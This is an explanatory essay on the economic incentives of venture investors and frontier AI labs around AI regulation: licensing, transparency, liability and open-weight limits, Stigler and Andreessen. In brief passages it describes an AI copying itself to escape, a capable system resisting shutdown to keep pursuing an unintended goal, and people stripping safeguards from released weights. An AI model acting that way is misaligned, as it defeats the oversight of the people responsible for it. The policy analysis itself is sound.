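# What venture investors and leading AI labs stand to gain or lose from AI regulation

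## How venture funds and AI labs earn money, and how a rule can favour one over the other

AI regulation consists of the laws and official rules that govern how companies build, release and sell artificial intelligence. Venture investors and frontier labs have argued over it in public since 2023, especially in the United States. Venture investors fund young technology companies, many of which build products on existing AI models or publish their own models for anyone to download. Frontier labs train AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. Each side says the other prefers policies that serve its own financial interests.

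Those accusations are claims about incentives. Checking them requires knowing how each business makes money, what different rules would cost it, and why companies sometimes ask for regulation, which economists have studied for more than fifty years. Knowing who gains from a rule does not settle whether the rule is wise, because an argument can be sound even if the person making it profits from it.

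### How a venture fund makes its money

A venture fund is a pool of outside money that buys stakes in young companies. In the United States, it is typically a limited partnership or limited liability company and commonly lasts at least ten years, according to Chambers' legal guide *Venture Capital 2025*. The money comes from limited partners, such as university endowments, pension funds, insurers and rich families. They do not choose the investments. They cannot lose more than they committed, according to Carta's *The anatomy of a modern fund structure*.

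The managers who choose the investments earn a yearly fee and carried interest, which is a share of the fund's profit. Carta's *Fund Economics Report 2025*, which draws on about 2,000 private funds, puts the median venture fund's fee at 2% while it is investing and its carried interest at 20%. Managers also invest some of their own money. In venture funds larger than $250 million, their median commitment was 1.5% of the fund.

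A $500 million fund on those terms collects about $10 million a year in fees. If the fund turns its $500 million into $1.5 billion, the managers' fifth of the profit is $200 million, leaving fees aside. If it loses everything, they lose $7.5 million of their own money. Managers who lose their investors' money will struggle to raise another fund, which restrains them somewhat, but the payoff still encourages them to prefer a small chance of an enormous success to a good chance of a modest one.

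Venture returns also depend on enormous successes. *Entrepreneurship as Experimentation* (Kerr, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2014) examined US startups that received their first venture money between 1985 and 2009. About 55% ended at a loss, while the 6% that returned more than five times the investment produced about half of all gross returns. The paper had to use estimates for the value of many failures and quiet sales, but reports that the result holds under a wide range of assumptions. Investors cannot pick the winners in advance. At one successful venture firm, the scores that partners gave companies when they first invested had a correlation of 0.1 with the eventual returns.

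A fund makes many cheap bets and puts more money into the few that go well. Kerr and colleagues illustrate this with a project that costs $110 to bring to market and has a 1% chance of being worth $10,000. On average it loses $10, so no investor should fund it. Suppose, though, that a preliminary test comes out well one time in ten, and that the project then has a 10% chance of success. After a good result, the project is worth $1,000 on average and still costs $110, for a gain of $890. Because a good result comes only one time in ten, the test is worth running at any price below $89.

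Suppose a regulation adds a cost of $100, which is not in the original example. If the company has to pay it before the test, the project is no longer worth pursuing, because the test is worth only $89. If the company pays only after a good result, the gain drops from $890 to $790 and the value of the test from $89 to $79. An investor thinking only of money should therefore care a great deal about when in a company's life a rule starts to apply, perhaps more than about how much it costs.

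### How a frontier lab earns and spends

A frontier lab sells access to its models. Individuals pay for subscriptions, software developers pay according to how much they use, and large organisations sign contracts. Customers usually don't receive the model itself, which runs on computers the lab owns or rents.

An AI lab spends its money on researchers and on computing power, both to train new models and to answer customers' requests. Training costs the same whether a thousand people use the model or a hundred million do, and the lab pays for it before the first sale. To recover that cost, the lab has to charge customers more than it costs to serve them, which it can do only while no cheaper model is nearly as good.

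Open-weight models, whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download and run, threaten that margin. They give startups a cheap base for products such as legal assistants or coding tools, but the lab then has to compete with a product that costs nothing beyond the computers needed to run it.

A leading lab's advantage also fades. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, estimated that a capability available only at high cost would become about ten times cheaper within roughly a year. If that is roughly right, a few months of official delay could cost a leading lab more than the paperwork. Some venture funds own shares in labs, so their interests partly overlap, but the two businesses earn money differently enough that a single rule can help one and hurt the other.

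### Licensing, transparency, liability and limits on weights

Under a licensing regime, a developer needs official permission before it trains or releases certain models. The developer has to pay for the application and delay training or release while it waits for a decision. It also risks a refusal, which may put a young company with one product out of business.

Transparency duties let a developer go ahead but require it to publish or report information such as test results, safety precautions and accidents. Laws often also require the developer to carry out the tests. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) lists the obligations that Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act places on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk": evaluation, adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave) and reporting of serious incidents. Most of the cost of meeting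 these obligations is fixed, so it does not rise in proportion to a company's sales.

Liability rules determine who pays when something goes wrong. For AI, the most important question is whether a developer has to pay for harm that other people do with its model. Under Ball's own proposal, private bodies overseen by government would certify developers that volunteered for inspection, and certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. This protection would presumably be most valuable to a company with many users and enough assets to attract lawsuits.

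Limits on releasing weights restrict or forbid the publication of some models for download. A law can impose such a limit without mentioning weights at all. Ball points out that developers of open-weight models often cannot monitor how people use them, and cannot guarantee other safeguards, because anyone who has the weights can strip the safeguards out, frequently with very little computing power. A law that required every developer to monitor users, or to keep its safeguards working after release, would ask for something an open-weight developer cannot deliver. (Ball thought in 2025 that the benefits of open models at the frontier probably outweighed their added risks, and that this could change.)

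Any of these rules can have a size threshold, measured in computing power, spending or revenue, below which it does not apply. Ball thinks lawmakers have often chosen badly by measuring the model, and he would rather regulate the company. A fixed threshold that covers only the most advanced models today will cover many ordinary ones in a few years, including those of smaller firms that may be unable to comply. It can also miss models it should cover. Several thresholds were set before developers began to improve models with large amounts of additional training after the main run, and Ball says those thresholds would have missed the resulting "reasoning" models. Mehta starts from the rules that keep banks solvent and arrives at a compatible approach, in which the heaviest duties fall on labs whose failure would damage the whole sector, and small and open-source projects escape most of the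 burden.

### Why a company might ask for regulation

The economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that regulation is as a rule "acquired by the industry", which then benefits from its design and operation. This contradicts the common view that businesses dislike regulation and governments impose it on them for the public's benefit. Stigler's reasoning starts from the state's power to compel people, which companies lack. An industry with political influence could ask the state for cash, but newcomers would enter the industry to share it, so the industry does better to ask the state to keep them out.

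Stigler noted that the Civil Aeronautics Board, which then regulated American airlines, had not allowed a single new trunk line since its creation in 1938. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation's power over the insurance of new banks had cut the rate of entry into commercial banking by 60%. Industries also want the state to hold back substitutes for their products and promote goods that people buy with them. In his example, butter producers want less margarine and more bread. For a lab that sells access to a closed model, open-weight models are a substitute, much as margarine is for butter.

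Stigler also tested the idea on the weight limits that every American state set for trucks in the early 1930s, when trucks were taking business from the railways. Limits were looser where farmers owned many trucks and where the railways specialised in long hauls, on which trucks were weak competitors. Both findings fit an explanation based on interest groups. But limits were also looser where the roads were better, as one would expect if states were trying to protect their roads from damage. Together, the three factors accounted for about half of the variation in limits on four-wheel trucks and about a quarter for six-wheel trucks, where the effect of road quality was statistically weak. Even in Stigler's own example, private interest left much of the variation unexplained, and the public interest had some part in the result.

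This theory is usually called regulatory capture, although Carrigan and Coglianese's *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* notes that Stigler never used the phrase in his article. A fifty-year retrospective in ProMarket lists overclaiming first among the article's weaknesses, with the line about acquired regulation as the main example. A milder version by the economist Sam Peltzman seems easier to defend. According to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), Peltzman accepts that a rule may do good on balance and still weaken competition. For example, drug companies in the United States must prove that new medicines are safe and effective, and large firms bear the expense far more easily than small ones. The banking reforms of 2010 were meant to make banks safer, but they also led many smaller banks to leave the business.

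Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, applies the argument to AI. A badly designed technology rule benefits a few large companies, while the burden is spread thinly over everyone else. The large companies therefore have more reason to organise, and Dickinson expects firms such as Google and Facebook to shape the rules meant to constrain them. That may well be right, but the same logic also applies to companies that want less regulation. Venture funds are also few, rich and well organised, and they can gain as much when a law fails to pass as an airline gains from a licence.

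Stigler's article also makes a point that people who cite it against AI laws tend to leave out, which is that small firms have more influence in politics than in the market. When the American government allocated quotas for imported oil in 1959, the smallest refineries received quotas equal to 11.4% of their daily input, while the largest received 3.8%. On this theory, an exemption for small developers in an AI law is unsurprising, and is weak evidence that the big labs lost the argument or never tried to win it.

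Stigler explained why an incumbent, a firm already established in its market, might want to keep others out. Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, worked out when an incumbent would gain from a rule that also raises its own costs. In their model, a dominant firm competes with many small ones. When the small firms' costs rise, they sell less, and the dominant firm can then raise its price or take some of their customers. It gains overall if, at its original level of output, the price it can charge rises by more than its average cost does.

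How much the price rises depends on the market. Working through their set-up gives:

*price rise = rise in rivals' marginal cost ÷ (1 + d / (s × r))*

Marginal cost is the cost of supplying one more unit, *d* is the percentage by which customers cut their purchases when the price rises by 1%, *s* is the percentage by which rivals expand supply when the price rises by 1%, and *r* is the rivals' share of the market. Suppose rivals hold 40% of the market and *d* and *s* are both 1. For every dollar the rule adds to the rivals' marginal cost, the price then rises by about 29 cents, and the dominant firm gains if the rule adds less than that to its average cost. If customers cut their purchases less, so that *d* is 0.25, the figure is about 62 cents.

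Salop and Scheffman write that a compulsory product standard may shut rivals out while costing the dominant firm almost nothing, if that firm already meets the standard. They also cite Oliver Williamson's analysis of an industry-wide wage agreement that raised every firm's costs but hit the small firms, which relied on labour, harder than the large ones, which relied on machinery.

Bruce Yandle, then executive director of the US Federal Trade Commission, added a political explanation in *Bootleggers and Baptists*, published the same year. His example was the laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists campaigned for them on moral grounds, and bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, liked them because they shut their competitors for the day. He argued that the most successful efforts to win favours through regulation are tied to a real public concern. He later said, in a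 line quoted in the Cato Institute's *Revisiting Bootleggers & Baptists*, that durable social regulation needs demand from both groups.

The bootlegger's presence has no bearing on whether the Baptist is right about drink, although people often use Yandle's phrase to dismiss a law by pointing at the bootlegger. Opponents of regulation can form the same kind of alliance, in which investors who would profit from light regulation join people who sincerely believe in open science or limited government. Yandle did not think that money explained everything, and he ended his article by insisting that people and their ideas make a difference.

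### A rule that costs $20 million a year

Suppose a law required every AI developer to spend $20 million a year on testing, audits and reports. That would be 0.05% of annual revenue for a lab that took in $40 billion, but 100% for a startup that took in $20 million, so the startup would have to close.

The lab also pays $20 million, so it does not necessarily gain from the law. If it keeps half of each extra dollar of revenue after the cost of serving customers, and picks up a third of a startup's sales when that startup closes, each closure brings it about $3.3 million a year. Six startups must then close before the lab breaks even.

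The lab gains more if the law keeps a serious competitor from getting established. A rival that took 1% of the lab's revenue, or $400 million, would reduce its profit by $200 million a year at the same margin. If the law makes such a rival ten percentage points less likely, the expected gain is $20 million, which covers the law's cost to the lab. If the lab already does the testing voluntarily, the law costs it almost nothing, so almost any harm to rivals leaves it better off.

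These effects all come from driving companies out or keeping them from starting. A fixed cost does not make it more expensive to serve one more customer, so surviving startups have no direct reason to raise their prices, and the formula above does not apply. Hviid and Olczak observe in *Raising rivals' fixed costs* that the traditional literature concentrated on variable costs, which grow with output. People who invoke "raising rivals' costs" against a reporting duty are therefore usually applying the theory to a case it did not mainly address, although Salop and Scheffman do mention that higher average costs can force firms out.

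If the law exempts every company with revenue below $500 million, the startup pays nothing. A company right at the threshold pays 4% of its revenue, a trailing lab that earns $2 billion pays 1%, and the leader pays 0.05%. The leader loses most of its reason to support the law, because the law won't force any small competitor to close. It might still welcome the heavier burden, relative to revenue, on the labs just behind it, but a cost of 1% of revenue is unlikely to stop a serious rival. A leading lab that supports this kind of law is therefore probably not trying to squeeze out startups.

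The threshold should also reassure a venture fund, at least if the fund's concerns are purely financial. The fund's companies pay nothing during the years of cheap experiments. A company that grows past $500 million in revenue does face a new cost, and at a 50% margin it needs another $40 million of revenue to make up for it. This matters a little because a fund depends on its most successful companies for its returns, but the cost is small relative to their success.

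Suppose the law changes again. The exemption stays, but developers above the threshold must now prevent anyone who runs their models from misusing them. The startup builds on an open-weight model from a large company. That company cannot meet the new duty once others have downloaded the weights, so it stops publishing new versions. If the startup was spending $4 million a year to run the free model on rented computers, and the same service from a lab costs $10 million, switching to the lab raises its costs by $6 million a year, or 30% of its revenue, even though the law places no duty on it. It can keep using the old weights, which nobody can recall, but its product will fall behind.

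The startup pays the lab for every request, so this is a variable cost and fits Salop and Scheffman's theory far better than the reporting duty did. One of their examples is Klor's, a shop whose larger competitor allegedly persuaded suppliers to stop selling to it. If those suppliers were the most efficient, losing them would have raised the shop's costs. Removing an open-weight model affects a startup in much the same way, except that the lab may also become the new supplier and collect the $10 million. The effect would be smaller if other developers, perhaps in countries where the law does not apply, kept publishing models of similar quality.

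An investor may have a financial reason to oppose a law even if it exempts small companies, because the law could stop the release of models that those companies use. Whether the law would have this effect depends on its text and on what open-weight developers can do.

### What money alone would lead each party to want

The table below applies this reasoning to four parties. It assumes that each party cares only about profit and understands its own position. These assumptions may not hold for real people, so the entries are predictions to test against what investors and labs said and did.

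Licensing both helps and hurts the leading lab, because a licence keeps newcomers out but waiting for one uses up part of a short-lived lead. The trailing lab's view of open weights depends on its strategy. If it cannot yet win customers with the best model, it may publish a good one free to push down the leader's prices. Startups that build on other companies' models want the developer to be liable, unless that makes the developer raise its prices or withdraw the model.

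The entries also differ in how much a correct prediction would show about motive. A lab with a closed model that calls for limits on open weights is acting in its financial interest, but it would do the same if it sincerely feared misuse, so the call reveals little about its motive. Behaviour that contradicts the table is more informative. Immediate costs and gains would not explain why a lab accepted liability without asking for protection in return, or why an investor fought a low-cost reporting duty that exempted all its companies. Possible explanations include conviction, fear of stricter laws later, and a mistake about what the law contains.

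| Kind of rule | Fund of startups that build on others' models | Fund of open-weight developers | Leading lab with a closed model | Lab that trails the leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing | Oppose; fewer suppliers would mean dearer models | Oppose strongly | Favour if it expects quick approval and rivals do not; oppose if the wait erodes its lead | Oppose if it must wait in order to catch up; favour if it already has a licence and newcomers do not |
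| Transparency duties | Accept if a threshold exempts young companies | Accept reporting; oppose any duty to monitor users | Accept, and favour if it already does the work; prefer a low threshold | Accept if cheap; prefer a threshold above its own size |
| Liability for users' misuse | Prefer that the developer pays, unless models become dearer or disappear | Oppose strongly | Oppose, but favour protection in exchange for certified standards | Oppose; favour protection if certification is cheap |
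| Limits on releasing weights | Oppose; a cheap input disappears | Oppose most strongly of all | Favour; a cheap substitute disappears at no cost to itself | Favour if it sells closed access; oppose if it publishes weights to win users |

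## The labs' licensing proposals of 2023

On 16 May 2023, about six months after the release of ChatGPT, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked a US Senate subcommittee to regulate companies like his own. He suggested that developers should need a licence for AI models above a certain level of capability (Hendrix, 2023, *Transcript*). Senator Dick Durbin said he could not recall large companies ever pleading with the Senate to regulate them.

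Licensing proposals fit Stigler's account of regulation, since a licence is a classic way of using the state to keep newcomers out. Three weeks later, the venture investor Marc Andreessen published an essay accusing AI companies of roughly that. Whether he was right depends on whom the licence would have covered and how the labs behaved when a government proposed actual rules.

### Altman's testimony

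Senator John Kennedy asked each witness for two or three specific reforms. Altman wanted a new agency that would license any effort "above a certain scale of capabilities" and could take the licence away. He also wanted models to have to pass tests before release, including one for whether they could copy themselves and escape onto other computers. Finally, he called for auditors independent of both the company and the agency.

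Senator Jon Ossoff asked where the line for licensing should fall. Altman said that the easiest measure was the computing power that goes into a model, but that he would prefer to list dangerous capabilities. When Ossoff pressed him, he named helping to create novel biological agents and influencing a person's behaviour or beliefs. Taken literally, the second might have covered chatbots already on sale. Another witness, Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, had just told the senators about a study in which opinionated language models changed their users' views. Altman was improvising at Ossoff's request, but his answer illustrates how much a licence's reach depends on its wording, which nobody had yet written.

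Altman said repeatedly that he did not want to burden small companies. He told Senator Peter Welch that the pressure should fall on OpenAI, Google and the few others in the lead, and that a rule a company like OpenAI could handle but a smaller one couldn't would itself be dangerous. He wanted to leave room for startups, independent researchers and open-source developers, but he thought that smaller models could still do great harm and that their developers would have to comply with some rules.

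He also told Senator Mazie Hirono that the licence was meant for systems approaching artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could do most of the mental work people do, and not for models with the capabilities of the time. OpenAI could therefore have kept selling GPT-4, its best model, without a licence. The proposal would have cost the company little at first, and its eventual cost would have depended on how soon more capable models arrived.

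Altman was much vaguer about liability. He did not claim that Section 230, the law that shields websites from lawsuits over what their users post, protected OpenAI. He said companies bore a lot of responsibility for their tools and users did too, and he offered to help work out a new framework. Senator Josh Hawley said agencies usually end up controlled by the industries they regulate, and proposed letting injured people sue AI companies instead. Altman asked whether they couldn't already do so, and agreed that clearer laws would be good. He had told the senators that this area of law was beyond his expertise, which may fully explain his vagueness, though a lab that cared only about money would probably also prefer a licence, whose cost it can estimate, to lawsuits of unknown size.

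Altman told Senator Kennedy that he owned no equity in OpenAI and was paid only enough for health insurance. That weakens the charge that he sought licensing for personal profit, but a chief executive can want his company to succeed without owning any of it, and OpenAI had investors who expected a return.

The other two witnesses help to show how far business interests explain a position on regulation. Christina Montgomery of IBM wanted Congress to regulate particular uses of AI, such as in elections, rather than the technology itself. She initially said that a new agency was unnecessary, and conceded only that some tools might need a licence. IBM sold AI to businesses and was not among the leaders in building the largest models, so licensing those models would have benefited it little and might have slowed it down. Marcus did not run a frontier lab, yet he asked for more than Altman did.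 He wanted a safety review, like the one for new medicines, before any product reached 100 million people, and an agency that could recall products afterwards. He also told the senators that regulation might keep out the "little players" while accomplishing nothing else, but evidently thought the risk worth taking.

### Microsoft's licensed models and data centres

Nine days after the hearing, Microsoft's *Governing AI* (2023) set out a similar plan in more detail. It divides AI into applications, the models underneath them, and the data centres where the models run. Microsoft thought that existing law could deal with most applications. It wanted new regulations and licences for highly capable models, preferably under a new agency, and duties for data centre operators. Fortune (2023) reported that the data centres would need licences too, and linked the plan to the testimony of Altman, whose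 company was Microsoft's close partner.

One provision would have required operators of AI that controls critical infrastructure, such as the electricity grid, to build in "safety brakes", which let people stop the system, and to run it only in a licensed data centre. Microsoft rents out data centres, so the second requirement would have sent some business to Microsoft and similar companies. The amount might have been small, since the rule covered only designated infrastructure.

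Microsoft also proposed adapting a principle from banking, where institutions must verify their customers' identities and watch for suspicious transactions. For sensitive uses of AI, the company that deals directly with the customer would have a similar duty. An open-weight developer could not fulfill that duty, but under Microsoft's wording it could fall on whoever built the application or ran the computers, so the proposal would not necessarily have ended open-weight publishing.

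According to the blueprint, nearly 350 people at Microsoft were already working on responsible AI, and the company had completed about 600 reviews of sensitive uses since 2019. Many startups have fewer than 350 employees. If a licence had required this kind of work, Microsoft would already have been paying for much of it.

Microsoft still supported licensing after the publicity around the hearing had faded. In September 2023, Hawley and Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had led the hearing, proposed a framework that included licences and an independent oversight body. Microsoft's *Developing and deploying AI responsibly* (2023) endorsed the approach as a sensible balance between protecting the public and advancing innovation. The framework was only an outline, however, and left open most of the details that would determine what a licence cost.

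### The case for a licence

The fullest argument for licensing came in July 2023, in *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023). More than a third of its 24 authors had a professional connection to companies that would need the licences. Four gave an affiliation with OpenAI, two with Google DeepMind, one with Microsoft and one with Cohere For AI, the research arm of another model developer, and a ninth worked on the paper as a contractor for OpenAI. The others came mainly from universities, think tanks and research institutes. The paper states that authorship does not imply an employer's endorsement or an author's agreement with every claim.

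Their argument for licensing rests on three features of advanced models. Dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, and developers may not notice them before release. Once a model is in wide use, its developer has trouble preventing misuse. Models also spread quickly, through theft, copying or open publication, and whoever obtains one can get round its safeguards. An agency that punishes violations may therefore act only after serious harm has occurred, whereas licensing lets it check a model first. Governments already require permission for risky activities in aviation, power generation, drug manufacturing and banking.

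A licence to deploy a model would work much like the approval of a new drug. The developer would have to show that the model met safety standards before releasing it widely. Anderljung and colleagues thought this might not be enough, because someone could steal a model before its release, or a company might use one internally without releasing it. They therefore also considered a licence for development, which could require security against theft and a risk assessment before training began. American law has precedents in the special certificates for experimental aircraft and the register of people who handle the most dangerous pathogens.

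The paper discusses licences alongside voluntary certification and ordinary enforcement, and finds them justified only for the riskiest activities, if other approaches look inadequate. It does not recommend introducing them at once, and says that licensing the models of 2023 could have placed an excessive burden on developers. This agrees with what Altman told Hirono. Both proposals are more moderate than "AI companies ask for licences" suggests.

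In 2023 nobody yet knew how to decide who should get a licence. Anderljung and colleagues acknowledged that there was no robust and comprehensive set of tests for dangerous capabilities. Drug regulators can examine clinical trials, but an AI regulator would have had to rely on its own judgement or on methods the labs were still inventing. Supporters could reply that this was a reason to develop the tests quickly, and the paper does give priority to standards, but it is also a good reason not to create the licence before the tests exist.

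The paper acknowledged the danger to competition. It warned that regulators who know less than the industry may fall under the industry's influence, and that even an expert regulator can increase the power of incumbents. It said the rules should be designed to actively combat this. It suggested subsidies to help smaller organisations comply, a waiting period before former regulators could work for the companies they had regulated, and a role for many interest groups in writing the rules. These are sensible precautions, but a legislature could easily adopt the licence without them.

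Their proposed safety standards would also have created a problem for open-weight developers. They thought developers should keep the ability to withdraw a released model at short notice, for example by not open-sourcing it until doing so appeared sufficiently safe. If an agency had made this ability a condition of the licence, developers could not have openly published any model above the threshold unless the agency already considered it safe.

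### How a licence could protect the companies that get one first

The most obvious protection comes from fixed costs, since an application requires tests, audits, security staff and lawyers whatever the size of the developer.

Delay also hurts a newcomer more than an established lab. If the agency took six months to review a model, a new company spending $10 million a month on staff and computers would need another $60 million from its investors before its first sale. An established lab would wait just as long for approval of its next model, but could keep selling its current one.

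However, waiting for a licence can also hurt the leader. It keeps the same head start over competitors that need licences too, but developers abroad or below the threshold do not have to wait. By Ball's estimate of how fast capabilities become cheaper, matching the leader's new model would cost about a third as much after six months. A licence is therefore most valuable to a leader whose closest competitors all need one.

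Established labs would also have had a large say in what the licence required. Kennedy asked Altman whether he would be qualified to administer the rules. Altman said he loved his current job, and OpenAI offered to recommend people who could administer them. Anderljung and colleagues expected developers to test safety practices that might later become legal requirements, although they also wanted academics and consumer representatives to take part. The labs knew more about their models than anyone else, so an agency that ignored them would probably have written bad rules. But a company that helps to write a standard is likely to end up with one it already meets, and Salop and Scheffman's theory predicts that such a standard will harm the company's rivals more than the company. Blumenthal warned at the hearing that the companies would easily outmanoeuvre any new agency that lacked enough money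 and scientific expertise.

But Altman told Senator Cory Booker that few companies could train the most advanced models in any case, because of the resources required. If a newcomer has to raise several hundred million dollars for computing power, another $20 million for a licence is unlikely to stop it. If the threshold were high, the typical startup would not need a licence. The leading labs would be protected mainly from well-funded companies just behind them and from open-weight models capable enough to require a licence.

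The threshold would not stay high, though. Altman said that a limit based on computing power would have to change as developers found more efficient methods. As training became cheaper, lawmakers would have to lower the limit to keep catching dangerous models, and it would then cover smaller companies. Altman promised both to license dangerous capabilities and to leave small developers alone, but these promises are compatible only while small developers cannot build anything dangerous.

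Altman also expected small companies to benefit from AI by building on larger companies' models. When Booker worried that a few firms would control the technology, Altman pointed to the many businesses that paid to build products on OpenAI's models. He thought having only a few frontier developers brought dangers but also benefits, since governments would have fewer of them to watch. A startup that builds on other companies' models could do well in that world, but it would depend on a handful of suppliers, including OpenAI.

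### Did the labs want strict rules?

OpenAI lobbied to soften the European Union's AI Act, the strictest major AI law under discussion at the time, which is evidence against the view that it wanted heavy regulation to keep competitors out. In TIME's *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, Perrigo (2023) used documents released by the European Commission to show that OpenAI had argued in 2022 against treating general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 as inherently "high risk", a label that would have brought demanding duties on transparency, traceability and human oversight. OpenAI wanted those duties to depend on what people used the system for. The version that the European Parliament approved in June 2023 did not treat such systems as inherently high risk, and placed fewer requirements on their developers.

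About a week after his Senate testimony, Altman said in London that OpenAI would try to comply with the European law but might stop operating in the EU if it could not. He soon said that the company had no plans to leave.

This lobbying does not necessarily contradict what he told the Senate. The "high risk" label would have applied to products OpenAI was already selling, while the licence was for more powerful models that did not yet exist. Someone who feared future systems but thought GPT-3 fairly harmless could honestly take both positions. A company that wanted to look responsible while postponing regulation could also take both. The lobbying does count against the idea that OpenAI wanted strict rules for their own sake, or thought any burden was worth bearing if smaller competitors had to bear it too.

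Specialists in AI policy also seem to have worried more about weak rules than about strict ones. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 of them about regulatory capture in the United States. Their main concerns were that industry influence would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that emphasised some goals at the expense of others. Fifteen described companies shaping which issues reached the political agenda, 13 mentioned advocacy such as lobbying, ten mentioned influence over academic research, and nine mentioned companies' control of information. Seven mentioned officials' deference to high-status people in the industry, and seven mentioned influence through the media. These impressions from a small group do not establish how often companies succeeded. But they give reason to doubt that "capture" must mean a licence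 that shuts startups out, which people who use the word against AI laws often assume.

Public comments are a more direct record of what companies tell regulators. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, analysed 2,664 comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. Businesses supplied less evidence than other commenters in comments of the same length, while universities, civil society groups and government bodies cited more research and legal sources. If businesses had been overwhelming officials with technical material, they should have supplied more of it than others did. Tran and colleagues found little support for the idea that industry can capture regulation through the information in its comments alone.

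However, citations are a poor measure of influence, and a company with access to senior officials may not need to cite many sources. Earlier research reviewed in the study found that well-resourced commenters, especially businesses, had disproportionate influence on final rules. The study also puts all businesses in one category, so it cannot show whether labs and venture investors argued differently.

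By 2025, OpenAI was no longer calling for licensing. In March it sent the White House its recommendations for a national AI plan, which called for a voluntary partnership between government and AI companies and relief from the hundreds of AI bills then before state legislatures. In May, Altman testified to the Senate again, and Fortune (2025) described his message as very different from the one he gave in 2023. When Senator Ted Cruz asked how a European-style system of prior government approval would affect America's race with China, Altman said it would be disastrous.

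This change is hard to explain if the 2023 proposal came purely from fear of powerful AI. Models had become much more capable since then, so by Altman's earlier reasoning the case for a licence should have grown stronger. The change is also hard to explain if he simply wanted to shut out competitors, because by 2025 he had more of them. One was DeepSeek, a Chinese lab that had released a strong open-weight model in January. OpenAI cited it in its submission as a sign that America's lead was narrowing. An American licence would have delayed OpenAI without binding DeepSeek in China, so a leading lab interested only in profit would have opposed it.

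OpenAI may have changed its position as much for political reasons as for financial ones. The new administration wanted less regulation, so a request for a licensing agency would probably have failed. Altman may also have changed his mind about what such an agency could do. OpenAI's position changed again in 2026, when it and other labs proposed federal rules.

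## Accelerationist essays by venture investors

In *Why AI Will Save the World*, published three weeks after Altman's testimony, Marc Andreessen (2023) accused some AI executives of wanting a cartel protected by the government. Andreessen helped create one of the first popular web browsers and later founded the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) with Ben Horowitz. By 2026 the firm managed $90 billion, and Birnbaum and Seddiq (2026), in *Andreessen Horowitz's Rising Influence Over Trump-Era AI Policy*, described it as a key adviser to the White House and to Republican congressional aides.

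Andreessen followed the essay with a manifesto in October 2023 and, with Horowitz, a political programme in July 2024. The three texts make four main claims: AI will not want to kill anyone, slowing it down causes deaths, regulation would create a cartel, and China would win if America held back. A reader could accept one of these claims and reject the rest.

### "Why AI Will Save the World"

Andreessen told an interviewer that he wrote the essay because a "hysterical freakout" had reached Washington (Shin, 2023, *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote ‘Why AI will save the world’*). In the essay, he rejects the fears that AI will kill everyone, ruin society with harmful content, take all the jobs, or cause crippling inequality, but he accepts that it will help bad people do bad things.

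He argues against the first fear by contrasting AI with animals, which fight to survive because billions of years of natural selection made them that way. He describes AI as mathematics and code that people own and control, and writes that it "is not going to come alive any more than your toaster will." He therefore sees no reason why it should develop motives of its own.

The weak step in the argument is from "not alive" to "has no goals". A chess program is not alive, but it reliably pursues checkmate. People who fear advanced AI mostly worry that a capable system will pursue an objective its developers did not intend and treat human interference as an obstacle, which it could do without being alive or hating anyone. Andreessen's point about evolution gives some reason to doubt that AI would have an inborn drive to survive, but a system with almost any long-term objective would have a practical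 reason to avoid being switched off.

Some other venture investors also found the argument unconvincing. *Savoring the AI Meal Without Being Eaten*, a rejoinder on Point Nine's blog, mocked the "not alive" sentence for packing so many questionable assumptions into so few words. Point Nine also funds startups, so an investor's business model alone does not determine their view of AI risk.

Andreessen makes a better objection when he asks what would falsify the fear, and how anyone would know that AI was becoming dangerous. Even Anderljung and colleagues, who favoured regulation, conceded that adequate tests did not yet exist. But the lack of tests also gives Andreessen less reason to be confident that the fear is mistaken.

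He then suggests that some AI researchers confess guilt to claim credit for important work, that others are paid to be "doomers", and that the movement as a whole resembles an apocalyptic cult. The critic Alan Jacobs, who annotated Andreessen's essay, sees no plausible way for AI to kill everyone, but complains that Andreessen called people names instead of answering the question. Jacobs also noticed that Andreessen calls AI tutors "infinitely compassionate" early in the essay, but a few pages later describes AI as only code that wants nothing.

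On misuse, Andreessen says that hacking, theft and making bioweapons are already crimes, and that governments should use AI to defend against them. He thinks that preventing the spread of AI would take a totalitarian world government, because anyone can learn to build it from free courses and papers. His argument is fair for small models, but the most advanced ones required so much computing power that few companies could train them, as Altman had told the Senate. A government can find and inspect a few companies. Criminal law also does little to deter attackers who expect to die or never to be caught.

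Andreessen borrows Yandle's "bootleggers and Baptists" for his cartel argument. His bootleggers are AI executives who want protection from startups and open-source competitors, but he stretches the category to include anyone who receives a salary or grant to promote alarm about AI. By that standard, an investor who earns money when AI companies grow would be a bootlegger on the other side. Andreessen discloses at the end that his firm is "thrilled to back" AI engineers, and he acknowledges that exposing motives is not enough.

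His proposals are friendlier to the big labs than the accusation suggests. He argues that big AI companies should build as fast and aggressively as they can, provided they get no protection from competition. He wants startups to have the same freedom, with no government assistance, and open-source AI to face no regulatory barriers "whatsoever". The last demand is the most extreme, since it would rule out even a light reporting duty for the developer of a very powerful open model.

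### The manifesto and effective accelerationism

*The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (Andreessen, 2023) extends the case from AI to technology in general. Andreessen argues that technology is the only lasting source of economic growth, that markets direct it better than planners can, and that growth makes nearly everything else possible. He lists existential risk, tech ethics, trust and safety, and risk management among the names for a campaign "against technology and against life". His main historical example is nuclear power, a clean source of energy that he says the precautionary principle kept from spreading. That principle is roughly the idea that a new technology should be shown to be safe before anyone uses it.

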